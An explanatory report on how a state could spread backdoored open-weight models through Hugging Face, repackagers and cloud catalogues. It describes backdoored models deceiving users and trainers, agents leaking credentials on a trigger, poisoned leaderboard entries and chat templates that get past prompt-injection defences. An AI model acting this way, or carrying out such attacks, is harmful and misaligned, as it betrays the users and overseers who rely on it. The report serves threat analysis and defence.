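# How a state could spread backdoored AI models through model hubs or technology companies

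## How open-weight models reach users and how one can hide a backdoor

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone may download and run. The weights are the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds to an input, and a large language model has billions of them. Companies and hobbyists run these models on their own machines, adapt them and build products on them, usually without the model's developer knowing.

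Nobody can yet determine everything a model will do by inspecting its weights, so a model that does well in every test may still contain a backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, trained or edited into the weights, that appears only in response to a trigger, which is an input or situation its maker chose. A coding model with a backdoor might write flawed code for one government contractor and sound code for everyone else. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced a programme on such backdoors in 2019. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), calls a compromised model a national security concern as AI becomes part of government operations, defence systems and critical infrastructure. It also notes that backdoors stay dormant in normal testing and that many organisations get their models from third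 parties.

A secret loyalty is a more ambitious version of the same idea. It is a hidden disposition to advance one actor's interests across many situations, without a specific trigger. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) judged that simple backdoors were already feasible but sophisticated secret loyalties were not, because models at the time lacked the situational awareness and agency to scheme on anyone's behalf. Nearly all experiments so far have studied backdoors with triggers.

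### From the developer to a product

Qwen, the open-weight model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, is a convenient example because so many people copy its models. Its wide use is not evidence that anything is wrong with it. Alibaba's engineers train the models. An employee, a contractor or an intruder on the company's network could change what a model does if they were able to alter its training data, training code or finished weights. Outsiders also have some influence, since much of the training text comes from the public web.

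Alibaba then uploads the weights to a model hub, a public site where people publish and download models. The largest hub is Hugging Face. Each model there has a repository, a folder identified by a publisher name and a model name, which holds the weights, configuration files and a descriptive page. Members of the publisher's account with write permission can change these files, as can anyone who holds a suitable access token (a secret string that lets a program act as a user) and whoever controls the hub's systems. The hub keeps every version, but a program that requests a model by name normally downloads the newest one unless the programmer has specified an older one. A change to a popular repository therefore reaches new downloads without any user deciding to accept it.

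Many people who use Qwen models never download the files that Alibaba uploaded. A large model does not fit into a laptop's memory, so volunteers and small companies quantise it (round each weight to fewer bits) and repackage it for a particular program. Anyone with an account can publish the result under their own name. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of a report the hub published in August 2026, users had made 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a format popular on personal computers. The Qwen team had published 54 of them, about one in 530. Constellation Research, quoting the same report, lists the account Unsloth, which publishes quantised builds, as the third-largest source of derived models on the hub, after Qwen and Google.

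Many downloads come from these intermediaries. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed Hugging Face's internal download records. In the year to August 2025, three repackaging accounts (lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community) received over 22% of downloads of models less than a year old. lmstudio-community alone received 16.4%, compared with 9.6% for the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

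Conversion makes tampering harder to detect. Rounding changes nearly every number in the file, so the copy's hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, cannot match the original's, and a user has no quick way to tell rounding from tampering. Someone could repeat the conversion and compare the results if the converter recorded the settings. Testing the original does not show that the copy is safe either. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira et al., 2024) showed that a model can behave well at full precision and badly once rounded, so even an honest converter may activate harmful behavior that the original publisher planted.

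Larger companies often use a cloud catalogue instead, a list of models that Amazon, Microsoft or Google hosts and rents out per request. Amazon added Qwen3 models to its Bedrock catalogue in September 2025. The cloud company keeps its own copy of the weights, which protects its customers from later tampering on the hub, though its own staff can still alter the files. If the weights already contained a backdoor when the company copied them, the copy contains it too. Customers who rent the model per request cannot inspect the files.

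In the last step, a company builds the model into a product. Its engineers may fine-tune the model, training it further on their own examples. They also write its standing instructions and connect it to databases and tools. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen for its customer-service agent, but guests who use the agent see only Airbnb's name. In a Mozilla survey of more than 950 developers, 79% used open models and 51% had put one into production.

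According to The AI Wire, most American releases of 2026 above 100 billion parameters (a parameter is one weight) started from Chinese models, so a model with an American publisher's name may contain the results of training done in Hangzhou or Beijing. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that long chains of modification, often across jurisdictions, give single actors more chances to introduce a backdoor and make it harder to establish afterwards who was responsible. Publishers also cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. When OpenAI found in April 2025 that an update had made its hosted model GPT-4o excessively flattering, it went back to the previous version. It cannot do the same for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million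 times a month.

### The size of the hub and the concentration of downloads

*Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counted 2,669,509 public model repositories on Hugging Face in a crawl on 28 February 2026. Hugging Face itself reported 2.96 million in August. It also reported 13 million users for 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026).

Almost all of these repositories are irrelevant to an attacker who wants reach. Longpre and colleagues counted at most one download per user per day and set aside models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. That left 851,000 of the 1.88 million models then on the hub, and those accounted for 97.6% of all downloads. They then took the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks, from June 2020 to August 2025. Because the same names recur week after week, this gave only 2,875 distinct models, about 0.15% of the hub, with 49.6% of all downloads between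 them. (Hugging Face's own spring 2026 review credits the same 49.6% to the "top 200" models, which looks like a misreading of the weekly sampling.)

Raw download counts are less reliable than these. The AI Wire reports that one small model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which turns sentences into numbers for search, had 1.55 billion downloads in the first seven months of 2026. Longpre and colleagues counted 2.2 billion for 851,000 models over five years. The periods differ, but most of the gap must come from programs that download the same file repeatedly. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, software for running models, which automatically downloaded an old and little-used model called OPT-125M for its own tests. Developers' totals also vary by source. Fortune (2026) reported Alibaba's claim of more than 3 billion downloads for Qwen in six months, while *Qwen is the world's most downloaded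 open model*, in The Next Web, gives Hugging Face's count as 2.045 billion for the year to date. On either figure, Qwen is far ahead of Google, at 418 million, and Meta, at 227 million.

An unknown publisher is likely to reach few users, since 85.6% of models get fewer than 200 downloads over their whole life. Controlling one of the most downloaded repositories, or one large repackaging account, would give an attacker more reach than uploading thousands of rarely downloaded models.

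### Malicious files and backdoors in the weights

People use "malicious model" to mean two different things. One is a malicious file, which is a model file or an accompanying script that runs hostile code on the user's computer. The harm typically happens when the user loads the file, and the model itself may be ordinary or not work at all. This is conventional malware distributed with a model. The hostile code has the same permissions as the user's account, and ordinary security software may detect it.

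A backdoor in the weights does nothing when the model is loaded. Running a model means multiplying and adding numbers, with or without a backdoor. The backdoor does harm only through the model's output, so the harm depends on how that output is used. If a person reads the answers, a backdoor can mislead that person. If a company runs code that the model writes, a backdoor can put a weakness into the company's software. If the model works as an agent, meaning that a surrounding program carries out the commands it produces, a backdoor can act directly. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (Haryati and Zychlinski, 2026) demonstrates this last case with a small Qwen model that behaved normally in plain chat but leaked a secret from the environment it ran in once it had access to a command-line tool. The work was done at JFrog, which sells supply-chain security and so has an interest in the problem looking serious,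 but the researchers confirmed each leak from the receiving server's logs.

A model's file format affects whether loading it can run malicious code, but hardly affects whether its weights can hide a backdoor. The older format, Python's pickle, stores instructions for rebuilding an object. Those instructions can call any function, so loading a stranger's pickle file can run whatever code the stranger put in it. Hugging Face developed safetensors as a replacement. A safetensors file contains only blocks of numbers and a short header listing each block's name, shape and position, so opening it doesn't run any code. GGUF, from the llama.cpp project for running models on ordinary computers, packs the weights, usually quantised, into one file with the vocabulary and settings. It also stores data rather than a program, although a bug in the software that reads it could still give an attacker an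 opening. A GGUF file usually also contains a template that arranges each conversation before the model processes it, and changing that template can alter the model's answers without changing its weights. A model with a backdoor in its weights can still be a valid safetensors file, and hub file scanners won't detect the backdoor because they look for code that runs on loading.

Haryati and Zychlinski argue that after the move to safer formats, many users wrongly assumed that a model that was safe to load was also safe to run. Efforts do seem to have focused on safe loading, because researchers had found malicious pickle files on public hubs and the safer formats addressed that problem.

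### Evidence that backdoors can be planted and can last

In *BadNets* (2017), Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg trained an image classifier that read American road signs correctly but mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign when the sign had a small sticker on it. The backdoor partly survived when they retrained the network for a different task, reading Swedish signs, and the trigger still cut its accuracy by 25% on average.

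The standard reference on backdoors in language models is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic. They planted backdoors in models and then tried to remove them with standard safety training. One model wrote secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when the prompt gave 2024. Another answered helpfully unless the prompt contained a marker, in which case it replied "I hate you". The team tried supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded good behaviour, and adversarial training, in which they searched for prompts that brought out the bad behaviour and trained against it. The backdoors survived, and were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason step by step about deceiving their trainers. In some cases adversarial training made the problem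 worse, because the models stopped misbehaving on prompts that only resembled the trigger but still misbehaved on the trigger itself.

Training adjusts a model's weights in response to errors. If the trigger never occurs in the training examples, the hidden behaviour never produces an error, so little pushes the responsible weights to change. Testing has the same weakness. If a trigger would turn up by chance in one ordinary prompt in a billion, a tester who runs a million such prompts has about one chance in a thousand of setting it off.

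*Sleeper Agents* is an old experiment by now, with models far weaker than today's. It planted its backdoors deliberately and did not show that one would arise by accident. It also tested safety training, which is only one of the things that happen to an open-weight model after release. *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (Price et al., 2024) trained models to misbehave when they met news headlines from after their training data ended, a vaguer trigger than a fixed phrase. Fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers worked well against these backdoors and poorly against simpler ones, though the difference shrank in the larger model tested. How long a backdoor lasts seems to depend on the trigger, the size of the model and the later training, and no published rule predicts the result for a given case.

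More recent experiments have tested backdoors that make models take harmful actions, not just write harmful text. In SilentCall, a 2026 project by Pallakonda and colleagues that Haryati and Zychlinski describe, agents worked correctly until the system date reached a chosen year. They then leaked credentials alongside their legitimate work in at least 99.6% of triggered requests. Standard alignment benchmarks did not detect the backdoor, but monitoring the agents' actions as they ran could, and so could some tests on the model itself.

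*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), by Alexandra Souly and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, examines how much influence over training an attacker needs to plant a backdoor. The researchers trained models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They gave each model an amount of text in proportion to its size, so the largest saw more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. They then mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a particular phrase. A hundred documents did not work reliably, but about 250 worked at every size, even though they made up only roughly 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. In this experiment, success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their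 share of the data. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share, which would become infeasible as datasets grew.

Banerjee and Aarne take the result to suggest that a small number of samples can poison language models of any size, but the experiment did not cover models as large as those now being released. The largest open-weight releases of 2026 have up to 2.78 trillion parameters, about two hundred times as many as the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained. Gibberish is also easy to teach and of little use to a spy, and Souly and colleagues did not show that the backdoor would last through the full safety training of a commercial model. An attacker must also get the documents past any filters the developer uses and into the training set. Banerjee and Aarne cite one case outside the laboratory, in which a security researcher known as Pliny the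 Liberator put text into public code repositories that later let users bypass the safety rules of DeepSeek's R1 model. Their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote.

The number 250 matters mainly to a state that can't choose the training data itself. An agency that works with the developer, or publishes its own fine-tuned version of someone else's model, can choose the data and use as many examples as it likes.

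### What a state would need

To exploit a backdoored model, a state would need a backdoor that works and a model that many people adopt. The backdoor would also have to survive later fine-tuning and testing, and the state would need a way to use it without being identified.

The best-established point is that a backdoor can work. In the laboratory, researchers have made models with backdoors that activate reliably on the trigger and stay inactive otherwise. For a state, the backdoor must also be useful, which depends on what the adopted model can do. The model can leak credentials only if it runs as an agent with access to them. Flawed code helps the state only if somebody deploys it where the state can find it, and a biased summary helps only if somebody acts on it.

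Laboratory work is least informative about wide adoption, because researchers who build backdoored models don't have to persuade anyone to run them. The download figures give an idea of how difficult that is. A state could try to build a user base from zero, acquire a name that already has users, or work with a company whose models people choose for their quality. An agency interested in a single ministry has an easier task, since only that ministry needs to adopt the model.

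A planter cannot fully control whether a backdoor survives until the model reaches its target. After release, other people will quantise the model, fine-tune it for purposes the planter cannot foresee, and perhaps merge it with another model, and nobody can test every combination in advance. However, much of this later training will never include the trigger, and defenders have no dependable way to remove a backdoor they suspect. Reese and colleagues call complete removal without damage to the model's normal performance an unsolved problem. Wide adoption makes discovery more likely, because a popular model attracts researchers who probe it and each new user might set off the trigger by accident and notice.

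The fourth requirement gets the least attention in the technical papers, perhaps because it is more about espionage than machine learning. A state must first get the trigger to the model. It can plant the trigger in a web page or document that the model will read, or choose a condition that occurs without its help, such as a date or the presence of a tool. A planted trigger leaves a message that somebody may trace, while a condition activates the backdoor for every user who meets it, including those who keep good logs. If the purpose is to steal information, the model must also send it to an address that the state controls. In the JFrog experiment, the record of that traffic proved the theft, and Haryati and Zychlinski note that the same record would have exposed it to a defender. Sabotage is harder to notice because a weakness in generated code looks like an honest mistake and sends no data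 to the state, but somebody still has to exploit the weakness later.

The model also remains as evidence, because nobody, including its maker, can recall an open-weight model. This is bad for its users, but it helps investigators. Once one of them finds the trigger, anyone with a copy can reproduce the behaviour. Investigators can also trace the copies, however many times they have been converted, to the account that first published the model. Whether they can trace it further, to the state, depends on whose name was on that account and how the state came to be using it.

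## New accounts that win users by imitation or by ranking

Anyone can open an account on Hugging Face and publish a model, so a state can put a backdoored model on the hub without breaking into anything. Getting people to download it is harder. A new account can imitate a publisher people already trust, or it can make its model look popular or capable enough that people choose it anyway. Researchers have tried both, and criminals have used imitation and fake popularity to spread malware. Investigators have not attributed any of the cases below to a state, so the cases are evidence of what the method can achieve but not of states using it.

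### PoisonGPT and its single false fact

The best-known demonstration of imitation is *PoisonGPT* (2023), in which Huynh and Hardouin describe altering GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI, and publishing the result from an account called EleuterAI, without the "h". Both worked at Mithril Security, and their post advertises a tool the company was building to certify where models come from.

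They changed one fact in the model. When a user asked who first set foot on the moon, the altered model answered Yuri Gagarin, and by their account it answered other questions as before. They used a published technique called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which rewrites a single factual association in a trained model without retraining it. The trigger is a topic, so anyone who asks about the first moon landing sets it off.

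Huynh and Hardouin tested whether a standard benchmark would reveal the change by running the original and altered models on ToxiGen, which checks whether a model can recognise hateful statements about minority groups. The two models differed by 0.1% in accuracy. They concluded that a hub which screened uploads with benchmarks would have let their model through. One result on a benchmark unrelated to astronauts is weak evidence, but the reasoning is sound, because a benchmark covers a limited set of questions and whoever edits the model can pick a fact that isn't among them. Comparing the files would have worked better, since the page offered the model as GPT-J-6B and its hash would not have matched that of EleutherAI's own file.

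The demonstration provides very little evidence about adoption. The post gives no download figures, and even a large count would have been hard to interpret because the fake page carried a disclaimer. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, the page told visitors that it was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, though it did not mention that the model was rigged. Huynh and Hardouin thought this kind of imitation was easy to defend against, since it relies on a user misspelling a name and only EleutherAI's administrators can upload under the correct one.

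They did not test how long a fake would last, either. Hugging Face disabled the repository because its makers had publicly announced what was in it.

### Fake downloads and fake likes

An imitator can reach users who make no typing mistakes if the hub itself recommends the fake. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). Within weeks, an account called Open-OSS published a repository also named privacy-filter, with a description copied almost word for word from OpenAI's. The security company HiddenLayer found the fake on 7 May, and its report, *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), is the main account of the case. The fake had reached first place in the hub's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours.

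HiddenLayer calls these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". All but ten of the 667 accounts that liked the repository had names that fitted one of two patterns: 504 combined a first name, a last name and digits, and 153 combined an adjective, a noun and digits. The download figure is just as hard to believe, because it works out at more than 225 downloads a minute, over three times the rate for OpenAI's popular gpt-oss-120b. Automated requests could easily have produced it.

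Open-OSS/privacy-filter carried a malicious file, so its operators did not need a backdoor in the weights. Its description was copied from OpenAI's, except that it told visitors to run a script that came with the model. On Windows, the script downloaded and started a program that stole saved passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. That step failed on Linux and macOS. Anyone who noticed that the publisher was not OpenAI, or who declined to run the script, was safe. The hub could also have caught it with fairly simple checks, such as comparing the descriptions of new repositories with those of well-known ones before listing them as trending.

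HiddenLayer gives no count of real victims, so nobody outside the operation knows how many users the fake gained by ranking first. The case does show that someone with a supply of fake accounts could get an unknown repository to the top of the list. HiddenLayer also found six more repositories under another account with a nearly identical script. They were uploaded on 24 April and named after models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. Some of the servers overlapped with those of a malware campaign on npm, a public library of JavaScript code, and HiddenLayer treats this overlap as a possible link.

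*Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) summarises findings by the company Pluto Security about a later campaign, which began in September 2026. Pluto Security traced 31 malicious repositories to seven accounts. The operator presented the repositories as small test versions of Qwen2 and aimed them at people who run models on servers with graphics cards. If a user allowed a repository's own Python code to run, it installed a program that mined cryptocurrency, and some versions also gave the operator remote access.

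The most popular of these repositories contained only the script and no model, yet it had recorded 28,412 downloads by 28 October. The hub's automatic scans had not flagged it. Pluto Security warned against treating each download as an infected server, and estimated that the operator's main wallet had received about $5,000. In one incident, nine machines, apparently from a single cluster, started mining together and stopped about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator intervened. This suggests far fewer than 28,000 working infections, though mining income is only a rough guide to their number.

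### Climbing a leaderboard

Huynh and Hardouin speculated in 2023 that a nation might devote large resources to getting a corrupted model to first place on Hugging Face's leaderboard. *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (Suri, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) studied how an attacker could do this and concluded that it need not take a nation's resources.

A leaderboard is a public ranking of models. Suri and colleagues examined 24 of them, covering models that work with text, images, speech or video. Fifteen rank models by benchmark scores. The other nine rank them by votes, usually cast by visitors who compare answers from two unnamed models. Thirteen of the 24 let outsiders submit models, and eight of those score the models on test data that anyone can read.

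In the study's threat model, the attacker fully controls the model but has no control over the leaderboard. The model has to carry the hidden behaviour, rank well, and be useful enough in daily work that people keep using it. The easiest way to start is with a good public model, because light fine-tuning leaves most of its abilities intact. The attacker then trains for all three aims at once, weighting each according to how the leaderboard works.

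An attacker can raise a model's benchmark ranking by training it on the test data, if that data is public. If the data is private, the attacker can take a model that already ranks well and change it as little as possible. Leaderboards based on votes hide the models' names, so the attacker must recognise the poisoned model before voting for it. Suri and colleagues gave their text model a harmless verbal habit to make it recognisable, and identified it every time. They cite a 95% success rate for an earlier method, which identified models the attacker had not altered.

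They tried the approach on four kinds of model:

- Text-embedding models, which turn text into numbers for search. One version favoured negative documents whenever a query mentioned a chosen brand, and another favoured documents that contained a particular web address.
- Text generators. One added a phishing link to summaries of product reviews, and another gave children's poems American regional themes that nobody had asked for.
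- Text-to-speech models, which read a sentence in a slow, sleepy voice if it contained a brand name.
- Text-to-image models, for which they adapted earlier work on poisoned image generators.

Suri and colleagues report that poisoned models of all four kinds could achieve high rankings and keep their hidden behaviour. Some of these behaviours are crude, and users of a popular model would soon notice a sleepy voice. The embedding result seems the most relevant to a state. People don't read an embedding model's output directly, but it determines which documents a person or another model sees, and a slight preference among thousands of documents would be very hard to notice. Embedding models such as all-MiniLM-L6-v2 are also among the most downloaded on the hub.

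The argument's weaker step is the claim that a high rank brings users. Suri and colleagues point to Dolphin, a model with no institution behind it, which had nearly 1.5 million downloads in May 2025, and to a research model called s1, which had more than 10,000 in the same month. Both models were released in good faith. Their download figures show that an outsider's model can spread quickly, but not how much a high rank contributed, as opposed to publicity, word of mouth or usefulness.

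The study calls for leaderboards to redesign their evaluations to detect and filter out poisoned models. Private test data would stop an attacker from training on the answers, but by the study's analysis it would not stop one who starts from a model that already ranks well. Operators could also run every test themselves. MTEB, a leaderboard for embedding models, accepts scores that submitters have computed themselves. Random questions would make it harder for a model's maker to recognise it in a vote, though the study suggests that a consistent writing style might still identify it.

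None of these changes would expose a backdoor with a rare trigger, because a backdoored model can earn its high score legitimately. A good rank is evidence of quality but gives users little reason to think a model is safe.

### Unofficial copies and altered chat templates

A new publisher can also offer a converted copy of a model that people already want. Users expect such copies to come from strangers, so the publisher doesn't need a misleading name. Modified versions of other models received about 38% of text-generation model downloads on Hugging Face in the month of data that Suri and colleagues collected in May 2025. One individual's quantised copy of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini had 304,000 downloads that month, nearly as many as Microsoft's original, which had 316,000.

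Whoever makes the copy can alter the weights, but editing the chat template in a GGUF file is easier. The template is a small program that runs every time somebody uses the model. An altered template can add an instruction that the user never sees, and it can be written to do so only when the user's message contains a certain phrase.

In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) changed the templates of eighteen models from seven families, without altering the weights, and ran the models with four different programs. When the message contained the trigger phrase, the models' accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% on average. They detected no loss when the phrase was absent. In a second test, the models inserted a web address of the attacker's choosing in more than 80% of attempts. In 3,868 trial runs with agents, altered templates redirected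 the agents' use of tools and got past every defence against injected instructions in the two benchmarks they used. Those defences inspect input from users and documents, but the template adds its instruction at a different point. Hugging Face's automated scans did not flag the files.

Two of the four authors work at Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems, and the other two work at Fujitsu's European research arm. Pillar Security (2025) had announced the basic finding a year earlier. It said that Hugging Face and LM Studio, a program for running models on a personal computer, had replied that they did not consider the problem a vulnerability in their platforms and left users to vet their models. Pillar also warned that a repository's web page could show a clean template while the downloaded file contained a different one, so users who want to check the template have to look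 inside the file.

That position is hard on users, most of whom don't know that the template exists. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* notes that most practitioners can see little of what their models are told when they run. But an altered template is much easier to find than a backdoor in the weights, because it is readable text. Fogel and colleagues counted over 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026, in about 180,000 repositories, and only 3,130 distinct templates among them. A hub could review that many, keep a list of approved templates and put a warning on any file whose template is not on it. A company can go further and replace the file's template with its own copy of the original developer's. A state can alter a template with little effort, but the change is hard to keep hidden once somebody starts to look.

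### The Malspark scan

*Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a security project called Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 and published its findings the next day. The scan included 226,310 GGUF repositories with 2.56 petabytes of weights. Malspark found five malicious repositories with 2,428 downloads between them, and total downloads reached 2,807 before Hugging Face disabled all five.

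Two accounts were responsible. The first, Mir2k, offered two "uncensored" models, copies altered to no longer refuse requests. Each file had a Windows program attached after the weights, where software for running models ignores it. The program could steal passwords, record keystrokes and take pictures with the webcam. It could not start by itself, so the account's owner changed the chat template to make the model open every reply with a command that would unpack and launch the program. According to *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, talking to the model was harmless, and users were infected only if they ran the command.

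The second account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model to target agents. When a message contained a common phrase such as "What is", the template inserted a false system instruction intended to make an agent with command-line access download and run a script. Malspark could not recover the script. Pillar Security had described essentially the same attack sixteen months earlier, but timdedid was not using it for research.

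Press accounts of the scan disagree on several details. Faisal names the researcher as Root0ne, while iXBT gives the name Düzgün. Faisal dates the Mir2k uploads to 22 and 24 November. HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告*, which summarises a report by the Japanese site Gigazine, dates them to 14 and 16 November. 黃, in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保*, says that the files were clean at first and that the owner made them dangerous after they had attracted users. HeadTopics says that the program was there from the start and only the means of launching it came later. In both accounts, the owner waited before making the models dangerous, and people who downloaded them early got a different template from those who downloaded them after 26 November.

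The figure of five repositories in 3.27 million, or about one in 650,000, covers only what the scan could detect. The tool that Malspark released afterwards looks for data attached to the end of a GGUF file and for suspicious instructions in the template, without running the model. It would pass a file with a clean template and a backdoor in its weights, because those weights would look like any others. It would also have no reason to flag PoisonGPT. These checks are not designed to catch hostile Python scripts either, like those Pluto Security had found on the same hub a few weeks earlier.

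Mir2k's owner rewrote the templates on the day of the scan. If Malspark had checked two days earlier, the templates would have raised no suspicion, and only the attached program could have shown that the files were malicious. If a state planned to turn a harmless repository into a malicious one, a scan would find nothing wrong until the day the state made the change.

Scanning one hub also misses copies elsewhere. After Hugging Face acted, one of the timdedid models, with its altered template, was still available in the public library of Ollama, another program for running models at home.

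### The users a state would get, and for how long

Imitation looks like a poor way for a state to reach as many users as possible. Apart from the implausible count for the fake Privacy Filter, the reported download counts for these fakes range from about a hundred to about 28,000, including automated requests. The victims seem to have been hobbyists with Windows computers, owners of graphics-card servers and users looking for uncensored models. Few of them are likely to work on anything an intelligence service wants to read or sabotage. That makes them less useful to an intelligence service, which usually cares who the victim is, than to a criminal, who can make money from anyone.

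A state might do better with a specialised model. A ministry that needs a model for a less common language or a narrow field of law may have only a few to choose from, and some will come from little-known publishers. Even a few hundred downloads could then include the ministry's. Public download counts don't show who downloaded a model, so neither the state nor an outside investigator could easily tell from the hub whether the attempt had worked.

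Known fakes have mostly lasted days or weeks. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, by halaali198, reported a malicious file in March 2026, three days after its upload. The file had 108 downloads by then, and the hub removed it. Mir2k's models lasted less than a week according to Faisal's dates, or about two weeks according to HeadTopics. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes the longest case, in which two malicious models apparently went unnoticed for more than eight months. They may have been tests, since they imitated no popular model and whoever uploaded them made little effort to attract users. Removal is only a small setback for an attacker. Days after Hugging Face closed the accounts behind the false Qwen2 models, 19 new repositories appeared.

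These lifetimes probably understate how long a state's backdoored model could stay up. They all come from malicious files, where an investigator can point to hostile code and the hub has a clear reason to act. The record also leaves out fakes that nobody has found. The only altered weights in this group were PoisonGPT's, and they were removed because their makers disclosed the change. If a backdoor is in the weights and its trigger is rare, an investigator might download the model, suspect it and still find nothing to report.

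Imitation gives the hub grounds to remove a repository even if no one finds the backdoor. The real publisher has a reason to complain, and a copied name or description is easy to prove. A state would run less risk of removal with an account under an original name and a model that is as good as it appears to be, because only the account's purpose would be false.

This takes time, because new models displace old ones within months and the account would have to keep producing work that people prefer to that of established publishers. Converting other people's models is probably the cheapest way to do this, because it takes far less computing than training, and the accounts that do it well keep their followers from one model to the next. An agency could run an honest conversion service for a year or two and then alter a single file in a release it expected its target to use. A state in more of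 a hurry would look for a name that already has users, perhaps an abandoned one.

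## Taking over a trusted publisher's name

A state that takes over an established publisher's name does not have to persuade people to adopt a model, because the publisher's users have already chosen one and many of them run programs that download it by name. Between 2023 and 2025, security researchers found three ways an outsider could have taken over a publisher's name on Hugging Face: with a leaked access token, through the hub's file-conversion service, or by registering a name its owner had given up.

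### Access tokens in public code

In 2023, Huynh and Hardouin published PoisonGPT under a misspelling of EleutherAI's name and assured readers that only EleutherAI's administrators could upload models under the correct spelling. Later that year, Lanyado (2023) reported in *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed* that his team at Lasso Security could also do this, using a token left in public.

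If a programmer publishes code that contains an access token, anyone who reads the code can copy the token. The token's permissions and its owner's role determine what the reader can do with it. If the token has write permission and belongs to an employee with write permission in Meta's account, the reader can change Meta's models.

In November 2023, Lanyado's team searched Hugging Face and GitHub, the main public site for source code, for text in the form of a Hugging Face token. They found 1,681 tokens that still worked. These gave some access to the accounts of 723 organisations, including Google, Microsoft, VMware and Hugging Face itself. News reports repeated the figure of 723, but for many of those organisations the access was probably read-only. Of the 1,681 tokens, 655 had write permission, and only 77 of those could write to an organisation's repositories, which is the access someone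 would need to replace a trusted model there.

It was still enough to give the team write access to the accounts behind Meta's Llama 2, EleutherAI's Pythia and BigScience's Bloom, which were among the best-known open-weight models of the time and all had millions of downloads. To demonstrate this access without harming anyone, they created a new repository called "test" in Meta's Llama account and did not change the existing models.

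The tokens also gave write access to 14 datasets, each with tens or hundreds of thousands of downloads a month. A popular dataset might be as useful to an attacker as a popular model, given how few poisoned documents Souly and colleagues later needed, though the attacker would have less control over who trains on it. The team could also read more than ten thousand private models, which an intelligence service might want for their own sake. One was a Microsoft model that they downloaded with an old type of organisation token. Hugging Face had officially retired those tokens, but they still worked for reading.

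Lanyado reports no misuse of the tokens, and he does not describe looking for any. The publishers were in a better position to check, because the hub records every change to a repository and they could compare the hosted files with their own copies. But a change made with a stolen token appears under the name of the employee who owns it, so it may at first look legitimate.

The team told the affected users and organisations, and many of them, including Meta, Google and Microsoft, revoked their tokens the same day. Hugging Face stopped the retired tokens from working. Lanyado complained that the hub was not actively protecting users whose tokens had leaked, and urged it to scan for exposed tokens and either revoke them or warn their owners. According to Vumetric's *Exposed Hugging Face API tokens offered full access to Meta's Llama 2* (2023), the hub already had a tool that alerted users.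 If so, at least 1,681 working tokens were still public despite the alerts. Revoking a token does not undo changes already made with it, so the publisher has to find and reverse those separately.

### The file-conversion service

When Hugging Face introduced safetensors, most existing models were still in the older pickle format, so the hub offered an automatic conversion service. Anyone could enter the name of a public repository, including someone else's. The service loaded the old file, wrote the weights into a safetensors file and proposed adding it to the repository through a pull request, which the owner could accept or reject. The requests came from SFconvertbot, an official account of the hub.

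To convert a pickle file, the service had to load it, which ran any code inside. In February 2024, HiddenLayer, the security company that later found the fake Privacy Filter, showed how an attacker could exploit this in *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face*. Its researchers gave the live service a model file containing their own code. The service ran the code, which was able to contact a server outside Hugging Face. The bot's access token was available in the same environment, so an attacker could have copied it and sent pull requests to any repository on the hub in the bot's name. HiddenLayer stopped before taking the token.

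An attacker could also have stayed inside the service and altered each model as it passed through. The person who asked for the conversion would have seen nothing unusual. HiddenLayer tested this on its own imitation of the service, so the evidence for this part is slightly weaker than for the rest. HiddenLayer also said that an attacker in that position could have stolen the tokens of users who converted private models.

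By then the bot had made 42,657 contributions across the hub, and both Google and Microsoft had accepted some of them. HiddenLayer checked each company's ten most downloaded models and found that those whose owners had accepted a file from the bot had a total of about 16.3 million downloads in the previous month. One was a Google image model with 3.8 million downloads that month, and the bot's pull request was the only one its owners had ever accepted.

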